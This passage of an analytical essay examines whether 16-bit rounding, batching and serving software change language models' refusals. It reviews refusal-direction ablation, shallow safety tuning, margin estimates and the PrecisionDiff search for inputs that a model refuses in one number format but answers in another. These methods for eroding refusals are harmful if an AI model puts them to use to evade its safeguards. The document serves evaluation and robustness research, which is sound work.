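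The measurements confirm that the margin matters a great deal. In 30 of the 59 diverging TinyLlama replies, the top two bfloat16 logits were exactly equal where the replies split. In the replies that agreed, the median margin at a comparison step was about 5.9, roughly 160 times the amount by which rounding typically changed a gap. The rounding error was nearly the same size in both groups, and slightly larger in the replies that agreed.

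*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the 0.125 spacing in the probabilities of the leading candidates at a point where two bfloat16 runs of the same model diverged. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap was 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. The gaps to the other three candidates are also whole multiples of 0.125 in both runs, to within the precision of the printed percentages. Bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32 would produce this pattern. The experiments used vLLM, a common program for running language models, and in this set-up the logits had evidently been in bfloat16 before vLLM converted them to probabilities.

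Other software computes the logits in float32. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the model MiniMax-M1 used a float32 output head. A patch that Yuan and colleagues wrote for vLLM does all the arithmetic in float32, including the output head. If a program stores the logits in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 afterwards, logits that were rounded to the same value remain equal. A float32 head also can't correct errors that were already in its input. When Du and colleagues recomputed TinyLlama's logits in float32 at steps where the margin was below 0.001, the number of matching replies rose from 41 to 63 in 100, but the other 37 pairs still diverged.

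### What one changed token does to a reply

Once two runs have picked different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so more precise arithmetic from that point on would not bring the replies back together. A reply that starts with "Sure" is likely to continue with an answer, while one that starts with "Sorry" is likely to explain why the model won't give one.

Du and colleagues found that between 49% and 100% of replies differed between bfloat16 and float16, depending on the model and task. The 100% figures come from Qwen-family models in which float16 produced invalid values, so they reflect float16's narrow range more than bfloat16's rounding. In a cleaner comparison, TinyLlama kept its bfloat16 weights and only the arithmetic changed, from bfloat16 to float32. Only 42 of 100 replies matched, compared with 41 between bfloat16 and float16.

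Many of these differences have no practical effect. On a set of 164 programming problems, 74% of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct differed between bfloat16 and float16, but the test result was the same for 97.6% of the problems. Correctness changed more often on maths problems, where nine of the same model's 100 answers were correct only in bfloat16 and ten only in float16. Overall accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16, so an evaluation that reported only the totals would have missed these 19 changes.

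Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes can move a benchmark score. They tested two reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, and two ordinary chat models. They ran each model on five sets of maths and programming problems with greedy decoding, using twelve set-ups that varied the GPU type (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the comparison in bfloat16, float16 and float32.

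The table gives results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. The length figures are standard deviations in tokens, calculated for each problem and then averaged.

| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, float16 | Accuracy, float32 | Length, bfloat16 | Length, float16 | Length, float32 |
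|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The study's headline figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, swings of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length, are these standard deviations. With 30 problems, 9 percentage points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 1.12 in float16. The large swings in length occurred in the reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the chat models were limited to 2,048.

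Wording changed far more often than scores did. More than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH500 replies diverged at some point across the twelve bfloat16 set-ups, compared with 2.2% in float32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) attributes the remaining divergence in float32 pipelines to the order in which numbers are added.

This experiment compares each format with itself on different hardware, so it measures how repeatable a format is, not whether bfloat16 shifts the answers in a particular direction. Qi and colleagues ran a smaller model from the same family in all three formats, sampling 32 replies per question, and found no consistent ranking among the formats. On AIME 2024 with the longer token limit, the model scored 29.9% in bfloat16, 30.9% in float16 and 28.4% in float32.

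### The mismatch between training and inference

Qi and colleagues mainly experiment with reinforcement learning, where rounding can affect the weights themselves. Typically, one program generates the model's replies quickly and another computes the weight updates. Both use the same weights and should assign the same probability to every token. But they divide up their sums differently, so their rounding errors differ, and the training program adjusts the weights for a slightly different model from the one that wrote the replies.

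The researchers generated replies in one program, scored them in another, and compared the probabilities the two programs assigned to each whole reply. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in float16 than in bfloat16, where it grew with reply length. They then trained a model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. With a common training algorithm in bfloat16, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. In float16, training stayed stable and accuracy reached 99%. Training in bfloat16 while generating the replies in float32 also prevented the collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long.

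The same mismatch could affect a model that learned to refuse through reinforcement learning, because its developer tuned the weights with one program's rounding and users get responses computed with another's. This is an inference, since Yuan and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems and did not measure refusals. Near-ties can occur at thousands of points in a long calculation, whereas a model may settle on a refusal within a few tokens.

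### The refusal direction

Inside the model, refusal has a fairly simple geometric trace. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer and each of these tokens, they averaged the vectors of each group and subtracted:

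r = (mean activation for harmful instructions) − (mean activation for harmless instructions)

This produced many candidate vectors. The researchers kept the one that most affected refusals on separate validation prompts while having little effect on the model's other behaviour. Its direction is the refusal direction.

Experiments on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters provide causal evidence that this direction, r, affects refusal. When the researchers removed the component along r from the models' activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

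Later work has found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as safety refusals and refusals for lack of information. The directions point different ways, but adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, which the paper attributes to a shared core of features. *Minionese* (2026), a study of refusals across languages, reviews two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm, read at the instruction, from a direction for refusing, read just after it, so a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

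Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification that makes rounding effects easier to estimate. If several directions contribute, a rounding error has to shift their combined effect to change a refusal.

### Why the first tokens matter most

Safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found this by comparing the pretrained and safety-tuned versions of the Gemma and Llama-2 models. Tuning makes a refusing opening very likely, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening much as any text follows from its beginning. If the reply begins as an answer instead, the tuning does less to stop it.

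A near-tie at the first token could let rounding change the whole reply, but there are only a few steps at which this could happen. In the TinyLlama maths experiment, 59 of 100 pairs of replies diverged, but Du and colleagues report that only 14 of these splits occurred within the first eleven tokens and four at the first. (Another measurement in the same paper showed no disagreement at the first token.) Most early near-ties would be harmless. A tie between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" changes only the wording of a refusal, and "I" can begin either a refusal or an answer. Refusal flips are therefore likely to be much rarer than divergence over whole replies.

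Some training methods produce shallower safety tuning than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. A model trained in stages therefore has more chances to switch to a refusal after it begins an unsafe reply.

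The model's internal signal of harm also persists beyond the start of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that normally begin the model's turn, inserted them later in harmful replies, and examined the activations at those tokens. The further the reply had gone, the easier it was to tell harmful and harmless replies apart from these activations. The activations at the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal, so once a model has started to answer, its activations may contain evidence of harm that has little influence on its next token.

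### An estimate of the margin

The refusal margin is the distance of an activation from the boundary between refusing and answering, measured along the refusal direction. If x is the activation, r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length one, and θ the position of the boundary, then

m = r̂ · x − θ

In a simplified picture, the model refuses when m is positive and answers when it is negative, so a rounding error changes the outcome only if it is large enough to change the sign of m. Real models have no such sharp boundary, because the output is chosen from the logits.

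Take an activation with 4,096 dimensions and round every entry to the nearest bfloat16 value. The typical relative error of one entry is about 0.17%, so the error vector has a length of about 0.17% of ‖x‖, the length of the activation. Assume that the error is isotropic, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction. Its typical component along any one direction is then its length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions:

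0.0017 ‖x‖ / √4096 = 0.0017 ‖x‖ / 64 ≈ 0.000027 ‖x‖

One rounding therefore shifts the activation along the refusal direction by about 0.00003 of its length. For a prompt whose margin is 1% of that length, the shift would have to be about 370 times as large to change whether the model refuses.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that a refusal flips. If the shift is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a refusal with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 16% at a margin of one σ, 2.3% at two and less than one in a million at five, so only prompts very close to the boundary are at risk.

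Averaging this formula over many refused prompts gives an expected flip rate of about 0.4σf, where f is the density of refused prompts at the boundary, provided that σ is small compared with the spread of the margins. For example, if the margins were spread evenly from zero to 10% of the activation's length, f would be 10, and with σ at 0.000027, about one refusal in 9,000 would flip. Prompts just on the answering side would flip to refusals at about the same rate if they were equally dense there, so unbiased errors would hardly change the overall refusal rate.

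### Where the estimate could fail

The estimate covers only one of the thousands of roundings in a forward pass. Du and colleagues measured the accumulated difference between bfloat16 and float16 in the vector for the last token. It was 1.05% of the vector's length in TinyLlama and 2.19% in Qwen2.5-3B, or 6 and 13 times the error from a single rounding. Their formula had predicted 0.4% for TinyLlama, so such simple estimates can be too low by a factor of two or three. The table applies the measured errors to a vector of 4,096 dimensions and adds a case in which 122 roundings, two for each layer of a 61-layer model, all shift the vector in the same direction.

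| Error | Shift along one direction, as a share of length | A 1% margin divided by the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One rounding | 0.000027 | 370 |
| Accumulated, as in TinyLlama | 0.00016 | 61 |
| Accumulated, as in Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00034 | 29 |
| 122 roundings in the same direction | 0.0033 | 3 |

With the Qwen figure and the same even spread of margins, the conditional flip rate rises to about one in 700.

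The last row shows why correlated errors matter most in this calculation. If the 122 roundings were independent, the shift would be about 11 times that of one rounding instead of 122 times. A shared bias would also move all prompts toward the same side of the boundary, and rounding would weaken refusals on average only if that happened. Truncation and the repeated-maximum case in attention are two known sources of bias, but neither necessarily points along the refusal direction. The chat template is another possible source, because the same template tokens follow every request and might pick up similar errors each time.

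The assumption that errors point evenly in all directions has some support. Du and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the bfloat16 and float16 logits lay along the direction that separates the top two tokens. The average was 0.025 in replies that diverged and 0.026 in replies that agreed, about the same as the typical error in a single logit, so the error did not favour the direction that would change the token. However, this test looked at token choices on maths problems, and the refusal direction could behave differently.

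Outlier channels are the main reason to doubt the assumption. These are dimensions of the activation whose values are far larger than those of most others, so their rounding errors are larger too. The typical shift from one rounding is really

0.0017 × √(r̂₁²x₁² + r̂₂²x₂² + … + r̂_d²x_d²)

where d is the number of dimensions. This equals the simple estimate when either the activation or the refusal direction is spread evenly over the channels. Suppose instead that one channel holds half of the activation's squared length. If the refusal direction has a component of 0.1 in that channel, compared with 0.016 for an even spread, the shift is about 0.00012 of the length, more than four times the simple estimate. If the refusal direction avoids the channel altogether, the shift is about 30% smaller than the estimate.

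Later layers can also magnify a rounding error. Most of a transformer responds smoothly to small changes, and TinyLlama's relative error grew slowly. Mixture-of-experts models can change more abruptly because a router selects which experts process each token. If rounding changes that selection, the layer adds the output of a different MLP, and the change can be far larger than 0.4%. In Du and colleagues' test of one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the bfloat16 and float16 replies matched in 34% of cases. This is within the range for the models without experts, so changes of expert were probably not the main source of mismatches in OLMoE.

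### The argument from low energy

Xu and colleagues argue that refusal is much more fragile than a calculation over the whole vector suggests, because the features that control it may be faint. Let h be an activation with d dimensions, and let Πh be the part of it that lies in the k directions that matter for refusal. They define the energy-concentration ratio

α = (‖Πh‖² / k) / (‖h‖² / d)

This compares the average squared size of the activation in a refusal-related dimension with the average over all dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the squared length of the signal divided by the expected squared length of the noise. Under their assumptions,

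SNR of the refusal directions = α × SNR of the whole activation

Noise that is equally strong in every direction contributes the same amount per dimension, so the refusal SNR and the overall SNR differ only in how much signal each dimension holds. If α is 0.01, the refusal SNR is a hundredth of the overall SNR. Xu and colleagues point out that having few refusal directions is not enough to cause this, since a single direction could hold a lot of energy. Their suggested range for α, 0.001 to 0.01, is a hypothesis fitted to the effect, chosen because it would explain why some models they tested lost refusals while their general language ability barely changed.

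The argument is compatible with the margin estimate. A low α doesn't change the size of the shift, but it implies that the refusal signal, and probably the margin, is small. The accumulated error in Qwen2.5-3B was 2.19%, so the activation was about 46 times as long as its error. Because SNR uses squared lengths, the corresponding ratio for the refusal signal falls with the square root of α, to 4.6 at an α of 0.01 and 1.4 at 0.001. At 0.001, the rounding error would be about 70% as large as the refusal signal, and a change of GPU or batch size would often flip refusals of even plainly harmful requests. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues, whose unmodified chat models refused nearly all harmful requests. At least for the residual stream in bfloat16, either α is higher than 0.001 or the error along the refusal direction is smaller than average.

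The formula assumes noise with a mean of zero, equal strength in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions. Xu and colleagues studied KV caches stored in a few bits, where many channels may share one step size. The absolute error is then roughly the same in small and large channels, which fits the assumption fairly well. Even in this case the fit is imperfect, since the error they measured along the refusal direction at the most sensitive layer was 8.2 times as strong in one model as in another.

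Bfloat16 gives every number its own exponent, so the rounding error shrinks with the number. If refusal depends on a channel with a value of 1 while another channel has an outlier of 100, bfloat16 still stores the 1 to within 0.4%. A quantiser that divided the range from −100 to 100 into 15 equal steps would store the 1 as zero or as a number several times too large.

The argument becomes strong again if refusal depends on a small difference between channels with large values. Bfloat16 values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so 100.2 and 99.1 become 100 and 99, and their difference falls from 1.1 to 1. Rounding changes each channel by at most 0.2% but reduces the difference by 9%. Matrix multiplications also mix the channels, so an error that begins in an outlier channel can reach the refusal direction in a later layer. Researchers could measure this by running the same bfloat16 weights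 in bfloat16 and float32 arithmetic and comparing r̂ · x for each refused prompt. The change in r̂ · x, divided by the prompt's margin, would replace both α and the assumption about the noise.

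## Tests that change only the 16-bit arithmetic

No published study appears to have compared a model's refusals in bfloat16 and float32 on ordinary prompts. Developers' safety tests don't make this comparison either, because they normally use bfloat16 as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the bfloat16 version of the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, and compares the 8-bit and 4-bit versions with that figure. If bfloat16 rounding had already weakened the model's refusals, this comparison would not show it.

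The experiments closest to this question keep the model's weights the same. Some switch between bfloat16 and float16, while others stay in float16 and change only the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Float16 is a reasonable stand-in for float32 because its rounding errors are an eighth as large as bfloat16's. Du and colleagues also found that float16 replies stay closer to float32 replies than bfloat16 replies do. So when a model refuses a request in one 16-bit format but not the other, the bfloat16 result probably differs from the float32 result more often than the float16 result does.

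### Inputs chosen to make the formats disagree

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*. They loaded the same weights in bfloat16 and in float16, and ran both copies with greedy decoding and the same settings. For each of 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, a program called PrecisionDiff searched for an input on which the two copies disagreed.

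In the main experiment, a search succeeded if the bfloat16 copy refused and the float16 copy complied. Searches of up to 500 steps succeeded for 68% of the requests with Llama-2 7B, 78% with Guanaco 7B, 94% with Vicuna 7B and 96% with Mistral 7B. As a control, Wang and colleagues loaded both copies in the same format, and the outputs were identical bit for bit. The disagreements therefore came from the change of format, not from random variation between runs.

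The opposite case, in which float16 refuses and bfloat16 complies, is more relevant to whether bfloat16 weakens refusals. Wang and colleagues tested both directions with a limit of 200 steps.

| Model | bfloat16 refuses, float16 complies | float16 refuses, bfloat16 complies |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 72% | 62% |

For 52% to 72% of the requests, then, the program found an input that the model refused in float16 and answered in bfloat16.

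Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreements are easier to find when bfloat16 refuses and float16 complies. They explain this by saying that developers aligned most of these models in bfloat16, so the boundary between refusing and answering suits that format. Llama-2 contradicts this, because its rate was higher when bfloat16 complied. Over all four models, the searches succeeded for 147 of 200 requests when bfloat16 refused and 129 when it complied, and Mistral accounts for 10 of the 18 extra successes. Wang and colleagues also argue that changing the format deforms the boundary systematically rather than just adding noise, but an asymmetry that reverses in one of four models is weak support for that. If anything, the results suggest that bfloat16 keeps refusals slightly better than float16.

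Wang and colleagues call bfloat16 the higher-precision format because it is the usual format for training, but float16 has three more bits of precision. Their headline rates of 68% to 96% therefore describe refusals that a model loses when it moves from bfloat16 to the more precise float16.

Wang and colleagues refer to five models in their introduction, but their average success rate of 84% covers only the four above. The fifth, Llama-3 8B, appears in a separate test with random sampling, where the success rate was 100%. With random sampling, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change which token is drawn even if the top two logits are far apart, so this figure isn't comparable with the greedy results. They also suggest that 4-bit fine-tuning made Guanaco more robust because it had the lowest success rate, but Llama-2's was lower.

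The scoring is a bigger weakness. The program classified each reply by looking for stock phrases in its first sentence, so a reply that opens agreeably and then provides nothing useful counts as compliance. The success rates therefore measure changes in how replies begin, and the share of replies with harmful content could be considerably lower.

The test may also have changed the weights slightly, not only the arithmetic. If a developer released a model's weights in float16, loading them in bfloat16 can round the weights as well as the activations.

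### Why a successful search is not a flip rate

PrecisionDiff shows that 16-bit rounding decides the outcome for prompts close enough to the refusal boundary. It is poor evidence of how often users would send such prompts. A search can push the refusal margin very close to zero, and the two formats can disagree once the margin is smaller than the rounding error. A better search would raise the success rate even if the rounding errors stayed the same size. Such a search could probably also find disagreements between two float32 runs that add their numbers in different orders.

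Similarly, two accurate kitchen scales may differ by only a tenth of a gram, but someone who adds flour a few grains at a time can almost always find a weight that one scale shows as over the limit and the other as under it. This doesn't mean the scales often disagree about ordinary bags of flour.

The comparison with random search suggests that the zone is small. With the same limit of 200 steps per request, random search found a disagreement for one of the 50 requests with Vicuna (2%) and none with Llama-2, which is one successful request in up to 20,000 steps. Two general methods for finding software bugs each found disagreements for 8% of requests with Vicuna and 0% with Llama-2, while PrecisionDiff found them for 72% and 68%.

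Wang and colleagues also ran an existing jailbreak search in float16 alone. Although the search did not target disagreements between formats, it found them for 50% of the requests with Vicuna and 8% with Llama-2. Prompts optimised against a model may therefore lie unusually close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where the number format matters more.

This is mainly a problem for evaluators, who may find that a model refuses a set of adversarial prompts in bfloat16 and wrongly assume that it would refuse all of them in float16. An attacker who can run such a search has little need for an input that works in only one format.

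### Ordinary prompts in bfloat16 and float16

In a side experiment in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) reran three pairs of models in bfloat16 and compared their scores with the earlier float16 results, using prompts that nobody had selected for disagreement between the formats. The paper is mainly about speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model propose several tokens and a larger model check them. With greedy decoding, the output should match what the larger model would write alone, apart from rounding effects.

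The table gives the share of prompts refused. The direct requests are 100 prompts from AdvBench, and the jailbreak set has 120 prompts, most of which wrap a harmful request in text meant to prevent a refusal.

| Larger model | Direct requests, float16 | Direct requests, bfloat16 | Jailbreaks, float16 | Jailbreaks, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.0% | 78.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.0% | 97.0% | 40.8% | 43.5% |
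| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.0% | 98.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% |

In bfloat16, two rates fell by a point or less, two rose by two or three points, and two stayed the same. These results show no sign of a general loss of refusals.

The wording changed far more than the refusal rates did. The paper's abstract gives 36% to 53% as the share of output that changed, but its results section gives the same range for replies that stayed identical. On either reading, roughly half of the replies changed. Kadadekar inspected 600 of the changed replies and found none whose refusal classification had changed. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5% of changed replies. Some replies outside the sample must have changed classification, because the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts moved by up to 2.7 points.

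The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect. Kadadekar reports that every difference passes a statistical test for equivalence within three percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 78% runs from 72% to 83%. An analysis that pairs each prompt's two replies could be more precise than that interval suggests. The Qwen models refused nearly all the direct requests in both formats, so an improvement would be hard to detect. Equal totals could also result from flips in opposite directions that cancel out. Without a float32 run, the study can't show whether both formats' results differ from those of more exact arithmetic.

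Kadadekar describes the experiment as a change of accumulator format, but the results are best read as an ordinary comparison of bfloat16 and float16 inference. The study used vLLM, where the usual format setting controls the weights and activations, while the GPU's matrix units still add at roughly float32 precision.

### Changing only the order of addition

When a server processes several requests in a batch, the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The weights, prompt, number format and decoding method stay the same, so batching is a clean test of small arithmetic differences. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) brings together four studies of this effect. The vLLM runs used float16 and greedy decoding, and none of the studies searched for inputs that would flip the model between refusing and complying.

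The initial study tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using batches of up to 32 requests. The automatic labels changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability questions, which test knowledge and reasoning, so refusals seemed more fragile than other behaviour.

A human reviewer then examined 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals that the phrase list scored differently. Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16%, or one case in 600, which is close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions. Refusals may therefore have seemed more fragile largely because of how they were scored.

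The corrected rate of 0.16% is approximate. It is 17/63 of the original safety flip rate, which Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), a summary from the research project behind these studies, gives as 0.6%. The small number of reviewed cases alone leaves a range of about 0.1% to 0.23%. There was also only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

Kadadekar's experiments with speculative decoding gave a similar figure. Speculative decoding checks several tokens at once, which also changes the order in which numbers are added, and it altered 267 of 2,859 float16 replies. In ten cases, or 0.35% of all comparisons, the automatic safety classifier's label changed as well. This count was not corrected by human review.

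Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026), a larger batching study, pooled results from 15 models. The flip rate on safety prompts ranged from 0.00% for TinyLlama to 2.39% for phi-2. The overall rates were 0.75% for safety prompts and 0.80% for capability questions, so the initial difference between them did not reappear. The pool appears, from its record counts, to exclude three models of 7 to 15 billion parameters that the project also tested. A low flip rate does not always mean that a model refuses firmly. SmolLM2, for example, refused only 25 prompts to begin with, so it had few refusals to lose.

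The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. This fits the idea that rounding affects refusals through the same near-ties that change any other text. The alignment method did not predict which models were fragile, and a model's ordinary refusal rate had almost no relation to its flip rate.

In the pooled results, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so changing the batch size made these models refuse slightly more often. Banterhearts reports that a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a million times, but that calculation treats every flip as independent. The study compared each prompt at batch size 1 with the same prompt at five larger sizes, so one unstable prompt could count several times. The scoring was also automatic, and if errors were as common as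 in the initial study, only about 65 of the 240 flips would be real.

Another study, which kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch, found flips mostly in the other direction, with 28 of 31 going from refusal to compliance. These flips come from three test conditions with 9 to 12 each, so they may largely be the same few prompts counted repeatedly. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. The total refusal rate showed no clear change, though the test could have detected a difference of about 4.7 percentage points. The direction of the flips seems to depend on the models and prompts, and neither study establishes a general drift toward compliance.

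The strongest evidence about the cause comes from Kadadekar's rerun of 55 cases whose labels had changed in the initial study. The rerun used an H100 GPU, first with ordinary vLLM and then with batch-invariant kernels, which make a request's result independent of the rest of the batch. Ordinary vLLM produced 22 label flips and 25 text changes, while the batch-invariant kernels produced none. This links the flips to the way the arithmetic depends on the batch.

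Kadadekar chose these 55 cases because they had been unstable earlier, so the 22 flips don't give a flip rate for normal use. More than half of the cases did not flip again on the H100, and only 15 of the 22 flips were in the original direction. Prompts very close to the boundary would behave this way, since a different GPU shifts the model's output slightly differently.

All the batching rates were measured in float16, and bfloat16 should be less stable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), another version of Yuan and colleagues' reproducibility study, measured how much the probability of the most likely token varied when only the batch size changed. Across four models and two maths benchmarks, the variation was 5 to 11 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and typically about 7 times. This is close to the ratio of their unit roundoffs,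 which is eight.

If flips increase in proportion to the rounding error, as the margin estimate predicts, the corrected rate of 0.16% in float16 would be about 1% in bfloat16. This rate counts flips in both directions between two bfloat16 runs. The earlier calculation, which assumed evenly spread margins, gave a flip rate of about one refusal in 700. If the 1% figure is more accurate, more prompts lie close to the boundary than that calculation assumed.

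### Comparison with random seeds and temperature

Most chat services sample each token instead of using greedy decoding, so the reply depends on the temperature and the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much these two settings affect refusals.

Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose replies received more than one label across the five seeds.

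| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Flip rates from batching are far lower. Kadadekar's initial study found real changes in about one case in 600, whereas varying the seed at temperature 1 changed the label of about one prompt in five.

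Larsen and Kadadekar measure flips differently. Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if any of five replies differs, while Kadadekar compares two replies at a time. Larsen also uses three labels instead of Kadadekar's two. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate over all settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

At temperature 0, decoding is greedy and ignores the seed, so repeated runs should give identical replies. Llama 3.1 gave identical replies for 73.4% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences between runs mainly to floating-point effects in batched inference. The models probably ran in bfloat16, since vLLM by default uses the format of the released weights and all four models were released in bfloat16.

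Some of the label changes at temperature 0 come from the judge. When a model gave five identical replies to a prompt, the judge still labeled them inconsistently for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. It ran with random sampling, which probably made its labels less consistent.

Llama's results, where the judge was more consistent, provide a rough check on the 1% estimate. Larsen's stability index for Llama at temperature 0 averages 0.985, meaning 98.5% of replies had the most common label for their prompt. Together with the 5.1% flip rate, this implies that two runs of the same prompt received different labels about 2.5% of the time. If a little under half of those differences are between full compliance and a refusal or partial answer, as they are over all settings, the rate of such differences is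 again about 1%. The match could be luck, because the models, prompts and scoring all differ from Kadadekar's, but it suggests that 1% is a better guess for bfloat16 than the 0.16% from float16.

With sampling, rounding matters even less. Switching TinyLlama from bfloat16 to float16 typically moved the gap between two logits by about 0.037. If a model had a 2% chance of starting its reply with a token that leads to compliance, a shift of that size toward compliance would raise the chance to about 2.07%. Under greedy decoding, the same shift would usually leave the chosen token unchanged, but would occasionally switch it from one that leads to refusal to one that leads to compliance.

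In Larsen's data, Llama's replies to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% of the 112 prompts falling below Larsen's stability threshold. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. If flips from rounding follow the same pattern, many of them involve requests where the right answer is unclear, and comparatively few involve the most dangerous requests.

### When a difference in software looks like a difference in precision

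People who compare number formats often change the software at the same time. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) provides a warning. It compares three small models in Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, and in the server programs vLLM and TGI. Ollama used 4-bit and 8-bit weights, while the other two used float16. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were:

| Test | Ollama, 4-bit | Ollama, 8-bit | vLLM, float16 | TGI, float16 |
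|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all safety tests | 85.8% | 87.6% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Direct harmful requests refused | 88.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts refused | 92.5% | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The 4-bit version scored 23 points higher on safety than the float16 version in vLLM. Banterhearts attributes the gap to the chat template, not to precision. If precision were the cause, the model would have become much less safe with four times as many bits per weight. A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that the software places around the user's message, and developers train a model to refuse with one template. Ollama's model files carry their own copy of the template, which may differ from the one that vLLM and TGI apply.

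Several observations fit this explanation. Replies from Ollama and the float16 servers shared only 20% to 28% of their words or tokens, compared with 67% for the two Ollama versions and 74% for vLLM and TGI. The two Ollama versions had similar safety scores despite their different precision. For Llama 3.2 1B, scores on knowledge and reasoning tests differed by only about four points across all four set-ups, so the change affected refusals much more than general ability.

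Banterhearts rates the template explanation "supported but not proven", because no experiment changed the template alone; the weight files and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) also differed. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because a language model judge agreed with the phrase-based labels on 82% to 86% of the Ollama replies but only 66% to 67% of the float16 replies.

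The direction of such an error is hard to predict. Llama 3.2 3B refused 54% of the direct requests on 4-bit Ollama and 69% on both float16 servers, the reverse of the pattern in the 1B model. A researcher who tested only one of these models could conclude that low precision weakens refusals or strengthens them, depending on the model.

Safety labels differed between vLLM and TGI for 60 of 1,404 prompts (4.3%), even though both ran in float16. That is more than 25 times the corrected flip rate from batching.

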